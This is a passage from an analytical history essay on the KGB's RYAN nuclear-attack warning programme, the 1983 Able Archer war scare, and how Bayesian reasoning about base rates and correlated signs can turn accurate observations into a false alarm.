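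Some of the signs make more sense as a description of how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared for war. Fischer gives the examples of stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle in large numbers. The KGB catalogue pairs the slaughter with the long-term storage of meat. East German officers also had to look for prominent Westerners who suddenly moved their families into secure accommodation. At the time, their own government was building bunkers for its political, military and intelligence elite and practising evacuations. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board noted an unprecedented Soviet emphasis on civil defence exercises in these years, so Soviet planners may have expected the United States to hold similar exercises before a war.

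Fischer suggests that the KGB institute behind the list had little experience of strategic warning and drew on the lessons of the German invasion in 1941. That is conjecture, but it would explain why so many entries concern the mobilisation of a whole society, since an army about to invade needs fuel, food, trains and hospital beds.

### From Moscow to the residency and back

Gordievsky called the result "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Headquarters demanded signs of a coming attack, so officers abroad had to supply alarming information even if they did not believe in the threat. Their reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more.

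Even an accurate report could mislead. Suppose that the London residency had reported an ordinary blood drive because headquarters had asked about blood supplies. Headquarters in Moscow would then have read about this routine event in a secret message from officers whose job was to detect a nuclear attack.

By August 1984, according to Wolf, the KGB was giving its operational units an assignment based on the list of indicators but not the list itself. It wanted to keep the list secret and to avoid stock phrases in the replies. The assignment contained one or two tasks for each of the five areas. An officer who received it could not easily tell why a detail mattered, or how many other signs would have to appear with it before anyone should worry.

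KGB evaluation units were to edit raw intelligence documents to hide the source before passing them to the analysts who monitored the indicators. Intelligence services routinely protect their sources this way, but an analyst who does not know where a report came from will find it hard to notice that two reports rest on the same newspaper article. The East Germans also mostly concealed the real subject from the agents who collected the information, so agents would often have been unable to offer an innocent explanation for what they reported.

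It is also unclear who was supposed to judge the reports in 1983. According to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that October that nobody had yet made any "central or principled decisions" about RYAN. The KGB had given "a few assignments" to some of its residents, including the one in Bonn, who reported every two weeks. But it had not decided where to put the centre that would assess the results. Kryuchkov hoped for a decision by the end of the year or early the next.

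This fits Miles's view that RYAN was unfinished in late 1983. It contrasts with the urgent tone of the February telegram, but both documents can be accurate. Headquarters seems to have demanded reports before it had organised a way to evaluate them. That would have made the programme useless as a finished warning system, but a single alarming cable could still have reached a senior reader. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington whom Fischer cites, wrote that RYAN cables fed into the Politburo's daily briefing books. He also complained that the programme took up far too much time.

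The evidence for the circle is uneven. Documents show that headquarters made the demands. The evidence that officers in the field were sceptical comes mainly from Gordievsky, though Wolf's memoirs also call the whole effort "a burdensome waste of time". It is hardest to establish that particular reports from the field made Moscow more afraid. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, described RYAN as a sort of "window dressing", which amounted to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. His description suggests that the officers abroad were producing mostly paperwork, but it may not fit 1983, because he took over the KGB only in 1991 and was a critic of the old service.

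### Signs without weights

Kryuchkov told Wolf that there were "thousands of characteristics" of war preparation, and that his directorate's ideas already filled seven binders. However, the KGB lacked a way of combining these signs.

The two services did not give the signs numerical weights or solve their software problems. They do not appear to have ranked the signs either, Fischer reports in his comments for Schaefer and colleagues. He also found no tipping point, meaning a number or combination of signs that would predict an attack. The documents mention the possibility of a false conclusion only in passing.

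The East German report of 1986 supports his account. It describes the work so far as collecting as many indicators as possible. Choosing the "key indicators", those that pointed most clearly to an attack, was planned for that year, and a plan for using computers was listed as future work. As far as the documents show, a duty officer who had thirty signs had no rule for deciding whether that was a lot.

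Weighting the 40,000 elements of the VRYAN model was a different problem from weighting the signs of an attack. Specialists comparing two countries' power could take figures for labour, raw materials and weapons and give each a weight that seemed reasonable. Nobody could prove the weights wrong, because national power has no true value to check them against. An analyst weighting a blood drive as a sign of attack would need to know how often blood drives happen before a nuclear strike and how often they happen otherwise. Since the United States had never prepared a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, the analyst could only guess at the first frequency.

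Nothing in the East German papers suggests that one computer did both jobs. In August 1984 Shapkin spoke of new research and procurement that would allow the KGB to transmit and evaluate RYAN reports in real time, which implies that it could not yet do so. The KGB had shared its catalogue with the East Germans and expected them to follow it closely. It may still have kept a scoring method from them, but withholding the weights would have made their joint work harder.

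### Expansion in 1984 and the East German effort

Wolf's record of his talks with Shapkin shows that RYAN was still growing in the middle of 1984, when Gordievsky says it began to wind down. In July 1984 a special commission under Viktor Chebrikov, then chairman of the KGB, created a new division to lead the work for the whole organisation. Andropov, the programme's main sponsor, had died five months earlier, but Fischer thinks it almost certain that he had initiated the change.

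The KGB set aside 300 posts for RYAN. Fischer writes that 50 of them had been filled, but according to Wolf's note the KGB had only "reserved" 50 for the new division. It was to have four sections. One would keep watch around the clock, with two people on each shift and about 15 posts in all. Another would monitor the indicators and revise the list, a third would follow military and political events in general, and the fourth would coordinate the work with Chebrikov's commission. The section names were still provisional. Shapkin considered training their staff the first priority.

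Shapkin also raised "the problem of not getting deceived" by the large number of Western measures and the indicators that pointed to them. The context suggests he worried less about a deliberate trick than about officers seeing many signs and concluding too much from them. Jones infers that Shapkin and Wolf were clearly worried that a false warning could lead Soviet forces to strike first, but Wolf's note does not mention such a strike. Jones also attributes to Wolf a passage about the need to keep checking whether events "actually constitute a crisis or not", but in the note that passage describes the planned work of the KGB's third section. The KGB had thus recognised the danger of misreading the signs and planned to assign staff to guard against it, but there is no record of how well they did so.

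The East Germans were slow to build a similar organisation. The heads of the Warsaw Pact intelligence services had agreed on recommendations in May 1982, but when Mielke met Chebrikov in February 1983, Chebrikov told him that the work was "definitely not finalized". Mielke issued Order 1/85, his order on early warning, two years later. A new unit to process the reports dates from April 1985, and the Stasi did not have all the relevant departments in the system until January 1986. Most East German collection for RYAN therefore came well after the events of 1983.

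Wolf's service nevertheless gave selected agents in the West equipment for sending urgent messages, because personal meetings and hidden packages were too slow for a warning of war. It created an "instant message" that went straight to the situation room and took priority over other reports. East German intelligence was also unusually well informed about NATO through its agents in West Germany. Fischer cites an estimate by German counter-intelligence officials that it may have obtained up to 80 per cent of all Warsaw Pact intelligence on the alliance.

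The Stasi's leaders did not entirely share Moscow's view of the danger. Mielke worried at least as much about a war growing out of a crisis in Central Europe as about a surprise attack, and he repeatedly asked the KGB to consider other ways a war might start. Shapkin replied that the KGB would do so after it had examined the case of a surprise nuclear attack. Fischer suspects that the East Germans were dragging their feet while appearing busy, and some of Wolf's officers thought Mielke was using the programme to extend his own power. Both could be true, because new offices and urgent orders brought influence whether or not anyone believed an attack was coming.

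### Reports until 1989

RYAN continued as relations between the two sides improved. The collection by Schaefer and colleagues includes twenty monthly KGB summaries from August 1986 to April 1989, organised under the same areas as the catalogue. The summaries are fairly sober. In 1987, for example, the KGB recognised that NATO had only "simulated" the move from peace to war in its autumn exercise. None of the summaries dates from 1983, so they cannot show whether the earlier reports were equally sober.

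The categories gave officers something to report in any month. The catalogue listed stricter policing in NATO countries as a possible sign of attack, and in October 1986 the KGB (1986) recorded tighter police controls in West Germany, France, Japan and several other countries, although it knew the reason was terrorism. In September 1987, a KGB document about signs of a sudden nuclear attack reported on the planned elimination of a whole class of nuclear missiles.

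The last summary in the collection is the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1989). It dates from April 1989, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and seven months before the Berlin Wall fell. The KGB noted that NATO's joint forces were training as planned, with no changes. Under politics, it reported that the US Internal Revenue Service had written instructions for its staff on what to do in a national emergency. Under civil defence, it described an exercise in Arizona in which fire brigades, police and medical services practised working together.

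## What RYAN did and did not cause in November 1983

None of the surviving KGB summaries covers November 1983, the month for which RYAN is best known. That month NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed aircraft in response. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow wrongly believed the exercise was cover for a real attack. If someone did, RYAN is an obvious possible cause, since its officers had spent the year looking for such an attack.

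### The exercise

Able Archer 83 ended a series of NATO manoeuvres called Autumn Forge 83. Earlier parts of the series moved real troops, including thousands of soldiers whom the United States flew to Europe. Able Archer, held from 7 to 11 November, was a command-post exercise in which staff exchanged messages about an imaginary war. In the script, as Miles describes it, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and crossed into West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on East European cities. When these failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out attack.

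Soviet intelligence had watched the exercise in earlier years, but it changed in 1983. A British report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive in November 2025, noted that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier scripts, NATO's forces had begun at General Alert. In 1983 the staff first sent messages that moved the forces there on paper from normal readiness, one stage at a time. To someone listening in, this would have looked more like the approach of a real war. The British dated the exercise from 2 November, apparently because they counted these early messages.

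The National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal. The missiles that NATO moved to field sites were the older Pershing 1A, with a range of at most 740 kilometres. Miles points out that Warsaw Pact observers knew these could not reach Moscow from West Germany.

### The Soviet alert

The most detailed account of the alert comes from Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe. He wrote it in January 1989, when he retired as director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. State Department historians printed his memorandum in an *Editorial Note* in a 2021 volume of documents.

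By the evening of 2 November, Perroots wrote, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were on heightened alert, with extra staff in their command posts around the clock. Regiments had orders to arm one squadron each and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft. A squadron at Neuruppin had an unexpected weight and balance problem and apparently got permission to fly without its jamming pods. Perroots's analysts concluded that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, which suggested that the weapons were real and meant for war.

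A month later, American signals intelligence produced a more alarming report. According to the report, Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet Air Forces, had ordered the whole 4th Air Army, in Poland, to go on alert, and the alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board added details. Soviet helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Air units stopped all flying except intelligence flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. There were more than 36 of these flights, significantly more than in earlier years. Some went over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas, probably to check whether American ships were moving forward. KGB headquarters also sent its residencies in Western Europe a telegram asking about raised alert levels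 at American bases and signs of an impending nuclear attack. The GRU sent similar messages to its officers.

| Date in 1983 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Soviet forces begin unusual preparations, most of which remain secret | PFIAB report |
| 2 November | Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany are on heightened alert | Perroots, in the *Editorial Note* |
| 4 to 10 November | Air units halt all flying except intelligence flights | PFIAB report |
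| 7 November | The main phase of the exercise begins, on a Soviet national holiday | Miles |
| 8 or 9 November | KGB headquarters sends its telegram | PFIAB report |
| 9 November | The script reaches nuclear use, and the Soviet alert ends | Miles |
| 11 November | The exercise ends, and the Soviet alert is evidently over | PFIAB report |

The board called the Soviet reaction unparalleled in scale for this exercise, but it was far from a general mobilisation. The CIA officials who answered Perroots in 1989 noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture. American intelligence found no large-scale Warsaw Pact preparations for war. Some Soviet missile bases did raise their alert level and practise launches. According to Miles, they stayed well below the level required for war, and the officers in the bunkers heard that the 7 November holiday, not Able Archer, made an attack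 more likely.

### Perroots advises against an American alert

Perroots saw the first report on the morning of 5 November. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots recommended watching carefully, because he thought the evidence did not justify a real alert, and Minter left his forces as they were.

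At that moment, American bases, including Ramstein in West Germany, were simulating the preparation of combat aircraft. The exercise had reached a stage NATO called Orange. Gordievsky later told his debriefers that Moscow's analysts expected a real attack to start from this stage. If Minter had begun arming aircraft, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations at the point they had been told to expect them.

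When Perroots gave his advice, he did not know about the nuclear preparations in Poland, which American intelligence reported only on 2 December. He wrote in the *Editorial Note* memorandum that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" had he known what he later found out. American analysts also missed the halt in Soviet flying for a week, because a weekend and the November holiday seemed to explain it. They raised a warning indicator only around 9 November, when satellite photographs showed fully armed fighters at an East German base.

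The PFIAB report called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", which is fair. In its reply to his memorandum, the CIA said Perroots feared that another officer in his place might recommend a precautionary alert. It accepted that commanders needed better and faster assessments from Washington. But faster reporting alone might have made things worse in 1983, because Minter would have learned that Soviet crews were preparing nuclear weapons but not why.

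### The American estimates of 1984

The American intelligence agencies gave their first joint judgment in a special national intelligence estimate in May 1984. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been elaborate and "somewhat greater than usual", but the analysts argued that Moscow had shown it did not expect an attack by readying only selected air units. They considered the Soviet talk of war mainly propaganda against American policy and the new missiles in Europe. A second estimate in August repeated the conclusion in almost the same words.

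Arguing from what the Soviets did not do is reasonable, because a government that expects nuclear missiles within days would normally send its submarines to sea and disperse its bombers. But the analysts never specified which defensive steps they would have expected from a frightened Soviet Union, so they could not say how many were missing. The board also found that they had assumed normal readiness in units they had no information about. The analysts admitted that they could not examine in detail how the Soviets might have judged recent NATO exercises, which was a large gap given how confident their conclusions were. They conceded, deep in the May estimate, that the Soviet talk of war might reflect a genuine worry about an attack in the near future.

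In June William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum that took Soviet fears more seriously. His warning staff had listed measures that were expensive as well as threatening. The Soviet army had stopped helping with the harvest, factories had switched from tractors to tanks, and conscripts were serving longer. Casey argued that governments rarely take such expensive measures merely to make an impression. His argument is good evidence that the Soviets were preparing for a greater risk of war over months or years, but it does little to show whether they expected an attack in one particular week of November.

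Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, asked why the Soviets had not raised their fears through diplomats if the fears were real. Some analysts suspected that Moscow wanted its activity to be noticed, to push Washington towards a softer policy. The halt in flying does not fit this theory well, because Soviet commanders kept it so secret that American intelligence overlooked it for days.

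British officials were divided too. The Foreign Office was sure something was wrong, and the British ambassador raised the matter with the State Department, where an official had prepared a sceptical briefing to "discourage the British". But Gordon Barrass, who served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, has said that the committee's report, which is still secret, was less alarming than the American report of 1990.

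### The case for a real scare

The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It gave several reasons. Relations were probably at their worst in twenty years. Andropov, who was probably the only man able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons at a moment's notice, was seriously ill. And in Warsaw Pact exercises, a NATO surprise attack always grew out of a large training manoeuvre. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises to hide its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.

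Even so, the board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". Nate Jones goes further and argues that the Soviets mistook a war game for the prelude to an attack. Miles objects that all but one of the documents in Jones's 2016 collection on the exercise come from the West. Those Western documents can show that some American analysts believed the Soviets were afraid, but this doesn't establish that the Soviets were.

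### The case against it

Miles searched the archives of the Soviet Union's allies for evidence of the scare and found mostly routine records. In September 1983 the East German defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, told his country's leader, Erich Honecker, that the exercise would unfold as in earlier years, but with 250,000 troops instead of 410,000. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer barely more than a page in its report on the autumn manoeuvres. It correctly identified the exercise as a rehearsal of how NATO would consult about nuclear weapons, authorise their use and prepare them for firing.

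Another East German report explained that the nuclear part of the script was "a function of the exercise's objectives" and did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. The report's title refers to Wintex/Cimex 83, a related exercise, though Miles notes that Warsaw Pact analysts regularly treated the two exercises together. The report shows that the analysts understood how such scripts worked, but not what they thought in November, so it is only limited evidence that they were calm.

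The Warsaw Pact also had intelligence on NATO's internal procedures. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff recalled that Soviet listeners monitored an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release channels and believed they would recognise a real order.

The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, covered only domestic matters. On 24 November it again dealt mainly with domestic questions, but decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Miles takes these details from the historian Mark Kramer, who calls the episode a "non-crisis". By contrast, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September, the Politburo held an emergency meeting the next day, although Andropov was absent. Andropov's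 security staff also said that his advisers made no emergency visits to his bedside, where they might have discussed Able Archer.

Soviet officials mostly denied the scare in later interviews. Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, said twice that the exercise had never come to his attention. General Viktor Yesin of the Strategic Missile Forces said that commanders had known NATO was holding an exercise and was not planning a strike. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered "a period of great tension" in 1983 but insisted that nobody had believed an attack was likely.

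These witnesses were speaking years later, and generals rarely want to admit that they panicked. But their accounts agree with the Politburo's agenda and with the allied files, which were not written for historians. Together, these sources make it very unlikely that the Soviet leadership considered a pre-emptive strike that week.

Miles's argument about the military alert is weaker. He argues, relying partly on a 2007 interview with Yesin, that the alert ended on 9 November. But the script turned to nuclear weapons just then, and commanders who feared an attack would have been unlikely to relax. The board, which used American intelligence from the time, says flying resumed only after 10 November, and its dates are probably better.

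He also wrote before the State Department printed Perroots's memorandum. In 2020 it was reasonable to complain that claims of a near-war rested, directly or indirectly, on Gordievsky. But Perroots makes clear that Gordievsky "knew nothing of a military alert". The evidence for the alert came from intercepted communications and photographs, so it stands even if Gordievsky was entirely wrong about Moscow's mood. It doesn't show whether the commanders were frightened, careful or answering one exercise with another.

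In *Article Review 1024* (2021), the political scientist Joseph Torigian accepts Miles's archival case but questions what it proves about the danger of the period. He compares the tension between the two countries to kindling and Able Archer to a match. If Soviet observers knew the script and saw a similar exercise every year, it was a weak match, and their calm is little evidence of what they would have done in a less familiar situation. He suggests that the false alarm Petrov handled in September may be a better test of how the Soviet system behaved under pressure.

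### Documents released since 2023

The National Security Archive sued for a copy of Perroots's original memorandum and lost its appeal in 2024. The State Department then removed the whole 15-page appendix from its published volume without announcing the removal. In November 2025 the Archive put the pages back online.

The same posting includes the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), an assessment based partly on secret Warsaw Pact writings. CIA analysts judged that the Soviets expected NATO to use nuclear weapons during a conventional war, most probably when Soviet forces threatened to break through on the Weser or reached the Rhine. In the worst case, NATO would strike massively on the first day. Able Archer took place in peacetime, so it matched none of these cases well.

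However, the CIA also judged that the Soviets lacked confidence in their ability to detect NATO preparing to use nuclear weapons. That judgement contradicts Batenin's recollection. Such doubt would give commanders a reason to arm some aircraft during an exercise even if they thought an attack unlikely. The agency said it did not know how far the war scare reflected real fear and how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had used it for their own ends.

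The posting includes one Soviet source, an article that Colonel L. V. Levadov wrote for the General Staff's journal in February 1984. Levadov complained that NATO's 1983 exercises had come so close to real combat conditions that training was difficult to distinguish from preparation for a large attack. The article was confidential, so he was not writing to impress the West. But officers in any army have reasons to call for more vigilance, and he was describing a whole year of exercises. No document in the posting records what Soviet leaders said to one another during Able Archer. The State Department's *Editorial Note* concludes that the reasons for the Soviet response remain unclear.

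### Whether the leaders were afraid

Accounts of 1983 often conflate three claims: that Soviet leaders feared an attack, that RYAN made them more afraid, and that RYAN's computer model in particular made them more afraid. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the other two.

Andropov's speeches and orders from 1981 onwards show that he worried about a surprise attack. But in July 1981 he told Mielke that Washington was preparing for war though not willing to start one, because the Americans were "not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them". In June 1983 he warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil. Fear of war through accident or misunderstanding is different from expecting a planned first strike.

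Other leaders sounded more alarmed in public. On 7 November the Politburo member Grigory Romanov called the international situation "white hot". Four days later the defence minister, Ustinov, told senior officers that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares." The board considered this a plausible explanation of the alert. But both men were giving speeches, and neither is on record as saying in private that an attack was coming.

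The Soviet reaction makes most sense if commanders thought an attack was unlikely but too serious a possibility to ignore. They moved nuclear weapons out of storage, which they would hardly have done if they had been certain of peace, but they did far less than they would have if they had been certain of an attack. The board came close to this view when it suggested that the mixed reaction reflected real uncertainty in Moscow. This view would also explain why so many officers could later say truthfully that they had never expected a war.

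### What RYAN added

The dates suggest that RYAN did not cause the alert. The fighter-bombers were on alert by 2 November, before the KGB sent its telegram on 8 or 9 November. Earlier RYAN reports could have made the commanders more nervous, but nobody has shown that any reached them.

The air forces' November alert may also have been partly the next step in a military programme that was already under way. In January 1983 the Soviet military had created a new readiness condition for a surprise attack already in progress. In October, a directive required the 4th Air Army to review how quickly it could prepare nuclear weapons, with a limit of 25 minutes to load one onto an aircraft and 40 minutes to load two. Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, inspected the 4th Air Army that month, and its crews apparently practised the new procedures.

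The telegram's existence is uncertain. Miles reports that no copy has turned up in the archives and that KGB officers who were in Washington do not remember it. Their not remembering it is weak evidence, because according to the board the telegram went to residencies in Western Europe. Kramer suggests that KGB sources passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them. Gordievsky later said that the exercise was a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern", which is much milder than the stories others have based on his account.

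The board, like Gordievsky, described a vicious circle of alarming reports and anxious leaders, but its clearest dated examples come from March 1984. That month the London residency sent Moscow a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable. The cycle may have started earlier, since Gordievsky told his debriefers that some reports London sent in the summer of 1983 might have fed the hysteria. He also suspected that the whole campaign might be a political ploy inside the Soviet leadership.

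Other evidence besides Kryuchkov's admission to Wolf supports Miles's view that RYAN was still unfinished. The KGB ran it from a research institute, until early 1985 officials called it a "problem" to be solved, and in February 1983 Mielke complained that its list of signs was too narrow.

Residencies and allied services were nevertheless already sending reports, which could reassure Moscow as well as alarm it. Rupp had the kind of inside information that RYAN's planners most wanted, and he reported from NATO headquarters that nothing was happening.

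RYAN may have had a clearer effect in Washington, through what Gordievsky told the British about it. On 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. Torigian, drawing on Miles's later book, believes this view helped lead Reagan to seek steadier relations. McFarlane said in 1988 that it had not. By his account, Reagan had long planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second, and thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending. The diary is a better guide than McFarlane's later account to what Reagan thought that week, but Reagan mentioned neither RYAN nor the exercise in that entry.

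### What the computer model added

The PFIAB report is inconsistent about the VRYAN model. The board first wrote that reliance on the model was "probably" a major factor in how Soviet leaders perceived the danger of a surprise attack. Two pages later it said the model's influence on the Politburo was unclear. The board cited no score for November 1983 and no decision based on one. Neither Perroots nor the witnesses Miles quotes connect the alert with the model.

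The model was also badly suited to setting off an alert. Five days of practice messages sent by NATO staff officers would not have changed the budget, labour and currency figures behind its monthly score, so the score would have been about the same before and after the exercise. A low score could have strengthened a general belief that the United States was becoming more dangerous, but several of the leaders already held that belief.

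The KGB's other computer project, the system for sorting RYAN reports, was still a plan. Some senior officials doubted that such systems would ever deserve much trust. Vadim Zagladin, a high-ranking party official, wrote in 1985 that American computers had often reported flocks of geese or forest fires as Soviet attacks, and that Moscow should be just as sceptical of its own machines. Soviet officers had already been sceptical in September 1983, when the General Staff immediately accepted Petrov's judgment that the satellite warning was false.

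## Why many signs can still give a false warning

Even with a finished computer system, the KGB's analysts would have had to decide how much a given set of signs should change their estimate of the chance of an attack. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which applies equally to an officer with a checklist and to an AI system. It also explains how accurate observations can lead to a false warning. Unless credited to a source, the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of real risk.

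### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The simplest version of the rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20 per cent chance of war is odds of 1 to 4. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), an article based on experiments at the CIA, writes the rule like this:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds of an attack, before the latest evidence, and R is the revised odds after it. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign army moves troops to a border, and an analyst thinks this is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. L is therefore 2, and odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance.

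Now suppose that a country prepares a surprise nuclear attack in 1 month out of 10,000. This is the base rate. A warning system looks for a pattern that appears in 90 per cent of months with real preparations and in 1 per cent of ordinary months. The likelihood ratio is 90, which is very strong evidence. When the pattern appears, the calculation is:

revised odds = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 90 = about 1 to 111

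A system with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent can still give mostly false warnings, because ordinary months vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If an attack is really being prepared in only one month out of 10,000, the pattern would appear in about 100 ordinary months and probably in the dangerous one as well. When the pattern appears, the chance of an attack is therefore about 0.9 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, as the same pattern shows with different starting points:

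| Chance of an attack before the pattern appears | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |

A Soviet officer who believed that a superior United States would be inclined to attack would start near the bottom of this table. He could become almost certain of an attack from evidence that should barely worry someone at the top. A low VRYAN score might have encouraged him to start near the bottom, though no known document shows the KGB combining the score with RYAN's signs.

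Experts can disagree widely about how likely an attack is during a real crisis. *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (Fisk, 1972) describes a CIA experiment that began on 30 August 1969, when some intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to attack China within a month. Six senior analysts' estimates of the chance ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Converted to odds, the highest estimate was about 23 times the lowest.

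A sign can also be weak evidence of a planned attack because it is almost as likely when no attack is planned. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976), gives the example of an Israeli finance minister who says the economy is one of "war and scarcity". An analyst might judge this remark 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an offensive and 80 per cent likely if it is not. The remark would then raise a 10 per cent chance of an offensive to only 12 per cent. Many of RYAN's signs, such as blood drives and late working hours, probably had the same weakness.

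### Twenty signs from one exercise

An analyst can apply the rule repeatedly, using the revised odds from one sign as the prior odds for the next. Suppose twenty signs appear in the same month, and each is twice as likely if an attack is coming. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by about a million, which raises the chance of an attack from the base rate of 1 in 10,000 to 99 per cent.

This is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that seeing one does not make the others more likely, either when an attack is coming or when it is not. If all twenty come from a single military exercise, an analyst who sees one can expect the other nineteen. Together they double the odds only once, and the chance of an attack is about 0.02 per cent. If the signs are only partly linked, the chance falls in between. With ten independent causes, for example, it would be about 9 per cent.

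Jones, writing in Schaefer and colleagues, notes that NATO's manoeuvres in autumn 1983 matched several entries in the KGB's later catalogue. The United States flew 16,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence, staff put on protective suits against simulated chemical weapons, and headquarters practised sending nuclear release orders in a new format. The catalogue also listed large exercises as a separate sign. An officer could therefore have counted one series of exercises as four signs.

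Analysts can also count the same event twice if they describe it differently. According to Fisk, one analyst in the 1969 experiment might list a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions to a war with China, while another listed a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials. The organisers merged such entries, but admitted that it was sometimes hard to make a complete list without overlaps. At Schweitzer's office, analysts who noticed that two items overlapped rated only one of them. The KGB's practice of hiding its sources made such overlaps harder to notice.

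A good way to find these links is to ask what else could explain the signs. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. If "no invasion" means that nothing unusual is happening, the troops are strong evidence of an invasion. If it means that the large country is applying pressure without invading, the troops are almost as likely either way, and L is close to 1. Similarly, signs that an exercise would produce anyway barely move the odds of an attack from the base rate. The exercise could still be dangerous, because an attacker might use it as cover.

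American warning staff had tried to list such alternatives in the 1960s. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, took 28 of the 123 indicators that the United States used to watch the communist countries. Five experts rated each one from −2 to +2 against seven explanations, including a planned surprise attack, a pre-emptive attack and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The experts agreed closely about many indicators and hardly at all about others. Some of their disagreements disappeared when they defined the explanations more precisely. Their agreement does not prove that they were right, but the exercise at least made them consider what a sign would mean if no attack was coming.

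### The signs that did not appear

A long list also produces many signs in ordinary months, even if every sign is independent. Suppose a service watches for 292 signs, as the East Germans did, and each appears in 5 per cent of ordinary months and 10 per cent of months with real preparations. The service would see about 15 signs in an ordinary month and about 29 in a month with real preparations.

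When an analyst sees twenty signs, the other 272 have not appeared. Each absence makes an attack slightly less likely, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 divided by 0.95, and together the absences outweigh the twenty signs. The combined likelihood ratio for all 292 is about 0.4, so the analyst should be less worried than before the month began. An analyst who counted only the twenty signs would again arrive at 99 per cent.

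This mistake is easy to make with intelligence reporting because sources report changes but rarely report that everything is normal. Schweitzer's office sometimes added an item for the probability that only the listed events would occur if an attack was coming. RYAN's compulsory fortnightly reports could have served the same purpose, but only if somebody had compared them with what an attack would have produced.

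Evidence also loses value with age. Zlotnick notes that a government's assurance in January is weaker evidence of its policy in February, because the government can change its mind. A system that keeps adding signs without removing old ones will raise its estimate of the threat simply because it has been running for a long time.

### Choosing when to raise the alarm

A 0.9 per cent chance of nuclear attack is small, but it may still be worth acting on. In the simplest version of the decision, a false alarm has a cost F, a missed attack has a cost M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the chance of an attack, raising the alarm makes sense when:

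p × M > (1 − p) × F

In other words, the odds of an attack must be greater than F divided by M. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 1,000, and a 0.9 per cent chance is well above that. A government can therefore reasonably act on a warning that is almost certainly false, as long as the action does little harm if no attack is coming. For example, it could ask a well-placed agent to check.

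How much evidence the government needs depends on the base rate as well as the costs. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who study how scientists should set standards of proof, argue that nobody can choose a threshold for evidence without the base rate. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and the costs above, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 10. If attacks were ten times rarer, the ratio would need to be about 100.

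Aviation has a similar problem with rare disasters. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, point out that missing a cracked wing can kill everyone on board, but cracks are so rare that a test sensitive enough to guard against this would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft. Cockpit alarms already go off so often that some fear pilots will ignore a real one. Frequent false alarms thus make later misses more likely, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

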